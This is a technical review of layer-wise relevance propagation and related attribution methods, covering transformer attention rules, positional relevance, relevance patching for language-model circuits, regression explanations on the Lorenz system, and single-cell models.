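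As a remedy, You and colleagues propose treating a whole attention block as one operation when propagating relevance, much as batch normalisation is merged with the preceding layer in image networks. They leave developing such a rule to future work. The remedy is simple for the product of three numbers, because Achtibat and colleagues' rule already divides the relevance of a product of $N$ factors equally among them. Treating $x_1 x_2 x_3$ as one operation therefore gives 8 to each input, whatever the order of multiplication.

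### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

The gaps in the last table are evidence against using leave-one-out as the standard. Leave-one-out had a smaller gap than both LRP methods on both data sets, and on IMDB its gap was less than half as large. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the perturbation test on IMDB removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out had scored each token alone.

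Leave-one-out also misses inputs that can replace each other. In the saturated function from the DeepLIFT example, $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, although removing both would bring the output to 0. Reviewers often repeat their verdict in several places in a long review, so this should happen often on IMDB. The scores also don't add up to the output. In the product of three numbers, they sum to 72, three times the output.

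The result also depends on what "removing" means. In the head with the tokens 3 and 1, masking the first token lowers the output by 1.76, and setting that token's value and key to zero lowers it by 2.03. For the second token, masking raises the output by 0.24 and zeroing raises it by 0.10. You et al. removed words by masking them in the attention layers, and they acknowledge that this may produce inputs unlike the training data.

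Leave-one-out is the right standard for finding out what would happen without one particular word. It also did very well in the LSTM tests, where Arras and colleagues deleted at most three words. But it doesn't divide the score among the words, so an LRP heatmap that differs from it is not necessarily wrong. The dependence on the order of multiplication is a more serious fault, because it gives different explanations of the same function, whichever standard is used to judge them.

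Neither set of rules is clearly better on BERT. AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap on SST and a smaller one on IMDB. BERT's feed-forward layers have no gates, so AttnLRP could not make the gains there that it made on LLaMa.

### Relevance for positions

Attention alone takes no account of word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some models add a position vector to the token's vector at the input. Others, including LLaMa, rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to this information.

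The ordinary rule for a sum handles position vectors by dividing relevance between the token and the position in proportion to their entries. If an entry of the token's vector is 0.5, the matching entry of the position vector is 1.5, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the token receives 0.5 and the position 1.5. A method that reports only the token's share would then lose three quarters of the relevance.

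Rotations happen in every layer, so Bakish and colleagues collect positional relevance separately in each. The rotation matrix $M_i$ for position $i$ receives half the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde Q_i$ and half that of the rotated key $\tilde K_i$:

$$R(M_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_i).$$

A token's final score is the sum of the positive entries of its own relevance and of its positional relevance in all layers. The other rules come from AttnLRP.

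Bakish and colleagues repeated Ali and colleagues' test of putting words back in order of relevance. On IMDB with LLaMa 2-7b, their method scored 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. They also removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the output, which should stay small. Their method lowered this error from 7.63 to 6.52 in one version of the test, and from 66.4 to 61.3 for LLaMa 3-8b answering multiple-choice questions without any training for the task. The abstract claims that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones, which fits the error results better than the first score, where the gains are small. The paper also credits the method with a 51% lower error on the small model Tiny-LLaMa, but that figure is for a variant that uses only positional relevance. The full method lowered the error by 39%.

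On DeiT, an image transformer, the new method's heatmaps covered more of each object. The new method scored about four points better on average when the least relevant patches were removed first, but AttnLRP did better in half the comparisons when the most relevant patches were removed first.

It isn't clear that position explains these gains. When Bakish and colleagues dropped the separate positive sums for each layer, the IMDB score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's, so the summing method matters at least as much as the new rules. Keeping only positive entries also stops the final scores from adding up to the output, although the rules conserve relevance. The rule for rotations gives the rotation matrix half the relevance whatever the rotation does, so even a rotation by zero degrees, which changes nothing, would receive it. The paper's "positional relevance" therefore largely measures how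 much a token's queries and keys mattered.

### Rules for operations instead of architectures

The rules above apply to particular layers, so someone has to adapt the software to each new architecture. The code for AttnLRP, for example, contains a modified copy of every model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to the basic operations that all these models share, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. Software for training networks already records these operations in a graph to compute derivatives, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

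The graph keeps only the numbers that the derivatives need. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder called a promise. It continues down the graph until it reaches operations that did store their values, recomputes $a$ and $b$ from these, divides the relevance and then carries out the postponed steps. In networks with skip connections, two such searches can end up waiting for each other, in which case the algorithm lets one continue without waiting. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the computing time grows with the size of the network no faster than for an ordinary backward pass. The extra memory depends on the number of postponed operations.

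The first version of *Always Keep Your Promises* has rules for 47 operations. They handled 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, speech models and Mamba. The other 25 nodes were 24 uses of a splitting operation in Mamba and one normalisation step in a speech model. The version on the ICLR 2026 website gives the coverage as 99.99%.

DynamicLRP's explanations were about as good as those of specialised software. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both had a gap of 1.46 between the perturbation curves, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients. DynamicLRP was 1.6 times as fast as AttnLRP but used 1.7 times as much memory. Gradient times input was about six times as fast as DynamicLRP, so a method that needs one backward pass in theory can take as long as several in practice. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP's gap was 1.77, against 1.69 for Zennit,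 a widely used LRP library. When two language models answered questions about a passage, the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in 93.7% and 95.1% of cases.

High coverage means only that nearly every operation has a rule, and that rule may not suit the model. For the image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias tuned the gamma rule by hand and skipped the softmax, as Ali and colleagues do. For additions, they suggest sharing out relevance in proportion to each term's absolute size. If 3 and −2 add up to 1, and the sum has a relevance of 1, the terms get 0.6 and 0.4, where LRP-0 gives 3 and −2. This keeps the scores small but counts the term that lowered the sum as support. Working one operation at a time also does not solve the problem with the order of multiplication, since the graph records products in the order the programmer wrote them.

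## Language-model circuits: replacing noisy gradients with relevance rules

The LRP backward pass assigns relevance to each input token and to every component inside a transformer, such as an attention head or a neuron. Researchers can therefore use LRP to look for circuits, which are small sets of components, and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour of the model.

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). A model that reads "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". The circuit for this behaviour consists of the components that determine which name comes next.

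### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a component by intervening on it. The model runs on the original prompt and on a patch prompt that differs in one detail, here "Anna gave a ball to", which should end in "Tom". Then it runs on the original prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by its value from the patch prompt. The effect of component $n$ is the change in a metric $\mathcal{L}$, usually the difference between the logits of the two names:

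$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the patch prompt. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, components that merely recognise English or expect a name should have almost no effect.

Testing each component requires a separate forward pass. In GPT-2 XL, testing all 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes.

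### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from one gradient:

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}(x).$$

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example, and recommends using it to find candidates and then confirming them with real patches.

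The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found this a good approximation for the outputs of single attention heads, but a poor one for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Patching the residual stream is a large change, and the normalisation layers distort its gradient. Saturation also causes errors. An attention weight near zero barely responds to small changes in its input, so the estimate is near zero even if the patch would raise the weight to one. In deep networks such as VGG-16, the gradient can also be noisy, or "shattered".

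Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two types of failure in attribution patching that cause significant numbers of false negatives. In a search, false negatives are more harmful than false positives because nobody runs a real patch on a component that seems not to matter. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and Wang (2026), *When Attribution Patching Lies*, one head ranked seventh by its true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect more than fourfold. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

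Zhang and Wang expand the metric one term further than attribution patching does. If the patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the error is

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Most of this curvature comes from the layers above the patched component, and the curvature of the component's own activation function hardly predicts it. Adding the missing term takes one more backward pass and lowered the error on IOI in GPT-2 from 18% to 12%. Splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 3%. For the language model Pythia-410M, however, the one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for the expansion. Another remedy, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes, averages the gradient along a path between the two prompts, as integrated gradients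 does. This is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference from attribution patching and replace the gradient with the factor that LRP assigns to the component:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \rho(n), \qquad R(n) = n(x) \odot \rho(n).$$

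The coefficient $\rho$ is the modified gradient from the small network, written there as $c$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
2. Propagate the metric backwards through the original run under LRP rules, which gives $\rho$ for every component.
3. Multiply each component's activation difference by its $\rho$, add up the products and average over many pairs of prompts.

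The table shows how the rules differ from the gradient and where Jafari and colleagues used them in their IOI experiments.

| Layer | Ordinary gradient | Relevance rule | Models that used the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Includes the change in the scale | Holds the scale constant | All |
| GELU or SiLU, $x\,g(x)$ | Includes the change in $g(x)$ | Holds $g(x)$ constant | All |
| Linear layer | Uses the weights | LRP-0, LRP-ε or gamma | All, with LRP-0 |
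| Gated product | Gives each factor full credit | Half rule | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Includes the change in the attention weights | Holds the weights constant | None |

In a linear layer, LRP-0 is the same as the gradient. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have no gated products, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only at the normalisation layers and the activation functions. Nanda had already suggested holding the normalisation scale constant.

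### A single unit

Suppose the metric is the output of one SiLU unit, $x\,\sigma(x)$. Attribution patching multiplies the change in $x$ by the slope of the curve at the original value. RelP multiplies it by $\sigma(x)$, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the same point on the curve.

| Original → patched $x$ | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.28 → 2 | 2.04 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
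| 2 → 3 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| −4 → 2 | 1.83 | −0.32 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the unit starts at the lowest point of its curve, where the slope is zero. Attribution patching misses the effect entirely, while RelP finds about a third of it. As the Mamba example implies, RelP is exact when the patch sets $x$ to zero. In the second row, the gradient is much better, and RelP is a fifth too low. A smaller change would not help RelP, because its line has the wrong slope at that point. In the last row, the unit starts almost switched off, and both estimates fail.

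The contrast is clearer with normalisation. RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 1) by 2.24, so its first entry becomes 1.34. If the patch changes the vector to (−3, 1), the scale stays the same and the first entry becomes −1.34, an effect of −2.68. The gradient estimate is only −0.27, because it assumes that the scale shrinks along with the first entry. Holding the scale constant gives exactly −2.68. But if the patch doubles the vector to (6, 2), the normalised output does not change. The gradient estimate is then correctly zero, while holding the scale constant gives 1.34.

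Swapping two names probably resembles the first patch more than the second, since it should change the direction of the residual stream more than its length. This would explain why RelP helps so much there.

### Agreement with real patches

Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives the correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

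| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
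| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP does better in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The gains are largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found the gradient unreliable. For attention outputs, the gradient was usually good already. The results are weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it is unclear how well RelP works at the scale where real patches take the most compute. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. It would still be 1 if RelP estimated every effect at a third of its true value.

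*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a good circuit either, because a circuit test intervenes on many components at once and their effects can interact.

Jafari and colleagues therefore also tested whole circuits, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation, so 1 is ideal. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average activation instead, so 0 is ideal. The units were features from sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the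 behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

### Circuits made of neurons

A feed-forward layer computes thousands of activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons look so inefficient because earlier studies used the entries of that vector instead of the activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

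They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each of four sentence types. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the sparse autoencoders. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Unlike Jafari and colleagues, they held the attention weights constant. They ran the final tests on the unmodified model, so the results do not depend on the LRP rules being right.

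The same method traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Picking neurons by hand could make the circuit look tidier than it is, but the interventions show that these neurons affect the answer. A follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups and describes the neurons.

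RelP's advantage over the gradient disappears for larger components. Arora and colleagues also ran the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose circuits consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. It measures how far circuits of different sizes fall from perfect faithfulness, so lower scores are better. RelP averaged 0.08 on five tasks, the same as attribution patching, and two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution patching to find neurons and cites its strong results on this benchmark. Those results are weak support for that use, because the benchmark's circuits are not made of neurons.

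Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to follow subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. They scored each neuron by its activation times $\rho$, which is its LRP relevance, and tested the top neurons by intervention. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but its circuit kept changing. Producing at least half of the effect took 42 neurons at the subject's position at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. The attention head that carried most of the information about grammatical number also changed.

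For the final model, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting these to their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Doing the same to all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, removed 83%. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers used RelP to find the circuit, but they also added some neurons by another method and pruned the set by hand.

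### Consistency and specificity

These studies searched for circuits using sentences built from a few templates. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit recurs across different examples of a task (consistency) and whether it matters more for that task than for others (specificity). They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units as ranked by EAP-IG or RelP. A task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of the examples.

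| Measure | Heads and feed-forward layers: EAP-IG | Heads and feed-forward layers: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent but hardly specific. Removing the circuit for one task hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on that one, because the circuits shared many feed-forward layers. Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

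The inconsistency of neurons does not contradict the small circuits for subject–verb agreement. The top 10% of neurons is at least 22,900 per example, over a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed. Most of them may have little effect, and their ranking could easily change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, but even the smallest contained more than 2,000 neurons, so a core of 200 could recur in every example and barely affect the average.

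The disagreement between RelP and EAP-IG is harder to dismiss. Their component scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits they found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Part of the disagreement may come from the direction of patching. RelP used the coefficients from the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged gradients between the clean and corrupted prompts. If two components are interchangeable, removing one from the clean run changes nothing, as with leave-one-out, but patching one into the corrupted run restores the answer. Patching in different directions can therefore give the same component very different ranks, even when both estimates are accurate.

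## Scientific data: choosing rules for single-cell models and the Lorenz system

Nobody knows the true circuit for a task in GPT-2 or Llama, so when two attribution methods disagree about it, there is no known answer to check them against. Scientific data sometimes come with a known answer, because researchers wrote the equations that produced them. Two studies from 2026 used such data to examine LRP. One explains forecasts of a chaotic system, a regression problem, and the other mostly explains how models classify single cells.

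### What zero means in regression

Most LRP rules come from work on classifiers, where a logit of zero means roughly that the network has no evidence either way. A regression network predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, and the meaning of zero depends on the units. On the Celsius scale, for example, zero is the freezing point of water. LRP divides up the output, so it explains the output's distance from zero even when that distance is not of interest.

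Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should choose the reference value. In their example, two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the higher bid sets the price. This price can be computed by the ReLU network used earlier to compare z-plus with the gradient, which outputs the larger of two numbers. Z-plus assigns 650 of the 1,100 to the first bidder and 450 to the second. But a seller who values the item at 1,000 wants to know where the profit of 100 came from, and only the first bidder offered more than 1,000.

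Subtracting 1,000 from the output doesn't answer the question, because the subtraction only adds a bias. With LRP-0 at the output, the bidders still get 650 and 450, and the bias absorbs −1,000. Letzgus and colleagues instead rewrite the last two layers without changing what the network computes. For an output layer without a bias, this amounts to capping every activation in the last hidden layer at one level $t$, chosen so that the capped activations account for exactly the difference from the reference value $\tilde y$:

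$$\sum_j \min(a_j, t)\, w_j = f(x) - \tilde y.$$

In the auction, one hidden neuron holds the sum of the bids, 2,000, and another holds their difference, 200. Both have a weight of ½, so $t = 100$ and each neuron accounts for 50. Z-plus then gives the first bidder 77.5 and the second 22.5. This split is much closer to the seller's view than 650 and 450, although the second bidder still gets some credit for a profit that the 900 bid could not have produced.

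The alternative is to train a second network to reproduce the difference near the reference value, but that network may rely on different features from the original. Judged against Shapley values on five small data sets, both remedies did substantially better than shifting or scaling the original explanation.

### Signs and the earlier geoscience benchmarks

A regression output can be negative, and inputs that lower it are often as interesting as those that raise it. Z-plus handles both badly. As with VGG-16's negative logits, it gives every input the sign of the output, and in networks with hidden layers it can also credit an input that worked against the prediction. Take

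$$f = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\, x_2)$$

at the input $(5, 1)$. For positive inputs this is just $x_1 - x_2$, so the output is 4 and the contributions are 5 and −1. Z-plus passes the whole 4 to the first hidden neuron, which divides it into 3.33 and 0.67, so $x_2$ appears to support a prediction that it lowered. A linear model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ directly would get 4 and 0.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, found this error using a benchmark with known answers. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells, and gave every cell its own piecewise linear function. The target was the sum of these functions, so each cell's true contribution was the value of its function. A fully connected network with six hidden layers explained 99% of the variance, compared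 with 65% for linear regression.

Over 100,000 test maps, the scores from LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The average correlation was close to zero for gradient saliency and SmoothGrad. Z-plus matched the absolute size of the true contributions better than it matched the positive contributions alone, as one would expect if it marked helpful and harmful regions without distinguishing them. This mixing disappeared in a linear model. The deep Taylor software returned nothing when the prediction was negative.

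The benchmark suits LRP-0 because the grid cells do not interact and the network is not very deep. In a follow-up on convolutional networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a composite came closest to the known answer, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, because its explanations were smooth and kept the signs. Adding the flat rule lowered the correlation to about 0.7. Z-plus explanations were smooth but again did not keep the signs.

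### The Lorenz system

Edward Lorenz published his system in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection in a fluid. Its state consists of three numbers, which change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z,$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. The state circles around one of two lobes, which together look like a butterfly, and now and then it crosses to the other. On a lobe, small errors in the starting point hardly matter for a short forecast. Near the crossing, where $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, a tiny error can decide which lobe comes next.

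In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026), Ieuan Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons, and its forecasts explain 99.99% of the variance. The inputs are standardised, so zero stands for the average state.

Higgs and colleagues compared three versions of LRP. One used LRP-ε with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in every layer. The other two replaced it in the penultimate layer only, one with the gamma rule and the other with z-plus. The ε scores resembled gradient times input. The gamma and z-plus versions both put more weight on the lower parts of the lobes, where $z$ is below 20, and z-plus also put less on the upper parts.

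The equations make it possible to check such scores against the physics. A small error $\delta$ in the state grows or shrinks according to

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \begin{pmatrix} -\sigma & \sigma & 0 \\ \rho - z & -1 & -x \\ y & x & -\beta \end{pmatrix} \delta.$$

Solving this equation along a trajectory for 0.25 time units gives a 3-by-3 matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ji}$ is the true sensitivity of variable $j$ in the forecast to the current value of variable $i$. The researchers computed a reference for each explanation method without using the network. For gradient saliency, the reference was $M$ itself. For gradient times input and LRP, they multiplied each entry by the current value of variable $i$. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they averaged the sensitivities along a path from a baseline state.

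Each family of methods agreed best with the reference built for it. Excluding the z-plus version, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The ε and gamma versions of LRP correlated at 0.95 with gradient times input, but using the z-plus rule in a single layer was enough to lower the correlation to 0.68.

These figures support LRP-ε less strongly than they seem to, because the LRP reference is gradient times input computed from the true equations, which favors rules that stay close to gradient times input. A rule that departs from the gradient to remove noise would score worse even if the noise were real. A network with three inputs and three hidden layers probably has little noise to remove. The gamma rule was also unlikely to give very different results, since it was applied to only one layer.

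### An audit of the model

Higgs and colleagues see LRP as a way to audit which variables the network uses in each region, and suggest looking at the gradient for the system's instability. Near the crossing, $x$ and $y$ are close to their average values, so gradient times input and LRP-ε assign them little relevance, although the forecast is very sensitive to them. A pale heatmap there therefore doesn't mean that the forecast is reliable.

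An audit is useful because a network can forecast accurately without having learned the dynamics. For six of the seven methods, the scores agreed better with the matching reference where $M$ stretches errors strongly in one direction, as it does near the crossing, although the network's forecasts were slightly worse there. The forecasts were best on the lobes, where the agreement was poorest. Errors do not grow quickly on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Part of the disagreement must come from the network itself, because gradient saliency is the network's exact derivative and also departed from the physics on the lobes.

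The paper advises against z-plus for regression targets that can be positive or negative. It accepts the rule in a study by Hilburn and colleagues, whose network estimates radar reflectivity from satellite data. That output can't be negative, and the researchers cared mainly about extreme values, so they wanted to see evidence for high values.

### Choosing rules for single-cell models

A gene-expression profile records how active each gene is in one cell. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applied LRP to two kinds of transformer pretrained on such profiles. Cell2Sentence turns a cell into a list of gene names, most active first, for a language model such as Pythia or Gemma 2. scGPT takes each gene's name together with its measured activity. The researchers froze the models and trained a linear classifier on each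 to predict the cell type, using about 61,000 blood cells and as many cell nuclei from the brain.

They could not derive the right rules from the data, so they ran a perturbation test on each architecture. As in the Mamba tests, the score was the gap between the two curves, and higher is better. The table shows LRP with two treatments of attention. One holds the attention weights constant, as Ali and colleagues do, and the other is AttnLRP. Attention rollout, an older method, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

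| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma 2 2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights constant | 1.198 | **1.085** | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP | **1.283** | 0.945 | **5.140** |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

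Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the treatment of attention that worked better for each architecture, choosing AttnLRP for Pythia and scGPT and constant attention weights for Gemma 2. All three models use the same rule for normalisation layers, but only Gemma 2 also needs the half rule, because it has gated products. The other methods perform inconsistently across models. Integrated gradients, for example, nearly matches LRP on Pythia but does far worse than a random ranking on scGPT.

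### When the test that picks the rule also vouches for it

The study used the same test to choose LRP over the other methods and then to choose the rules within LRP, so the winning score is partly inflated by selection. If two rule sets are equally good and each score contains random error with standard deviation $s$, the higher score exceeds the true value by $0.56s$ on average. The excess grows with the number of candidates. For a search over 2,592 settings, like the one for VGG-13, it would be about $3.5s$ if the errors were independent.

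The comparison covered only two rule sets, so the inflation should be small compared with LRP's lead on Gemma 2 and scGPT. But on Pythia, constant attention weights beat integrated gradients by only 0.04, and the choice between the two treatments of attention is based on differences of 4% to 15%. The table gives no error margins, so it is hard to tell whether Gemma 2 needs a different attention rule.

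Choosing the rules on some cells and scoring them on others would remove the inflation. The perturbation test would still have its known bias towards genes whose removal merely confuses the model, because a rule that finds such genes would score best on both sets of cells.

A better safeguard is evidence that played no part in the choice, and the study has some:

- **Marker genes.** Biologists already know genes that are typical of particular cell types. LRP ranked these markers far higher than a plain ranking by gene activity did. For the 22 blood subtypes, the markers also ranked higher when the model's answer was correct. But a model may rely on other genes for good reasons, so the markers test whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful.
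- **Removing a different input.** In a second task, scGPT and an added network, STATE, predicted how a cell responds when an experimenter changes the activity of one gene. Deleting the input that names the changed gene lowered the correlation with the true response from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance of that input had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the resulting changes in the output.
- **Swapping the rule.** Replacing AttnLRP with constant attention weights in STATE left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the analysis. The choice of attention rule therefore hardly matters for this model, though the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right.

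The data for the second task came from a simulation of 128 genes in which it was known which genes regulate which, so the researchers could also compare relevance with the true links. In one test, they assumed that an analyst knows the links only among the six genes that respond most to each change. LRP recovered these links better than a control that picked target genes at random, but it did no significantly better on the true network than on randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. LRP had found the genes that respond strongly, but it had not identified which of them the changed gene regulates directly.

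### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Its items include the exact output explained, the unit that counts as a feature, the reference, and any change made for display, such as taking absolute values. It also includes a randomisation check and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. They recommend using several faithfulness measures because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

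Sarpong and Commey name the conservation rule as one of five choices that define an attribution method, yet none of their checklist's ten items covers it. Researchers could complete the list without stating which LRP rule they used in which layer. Readers need that information, along with the values of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ and the treatment of biases. In regression they also need to know how the researchers scaled the output, since the scaling determines which target value zero represents.

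A study that picks its rules by a score should list every candidate with its result, as the single-cell study does for its two treatments of attention. It should also state which data were used to choose the rules and which were used for the final results. Repeating the main analysis with the second-best rule takes little computing time and shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice.
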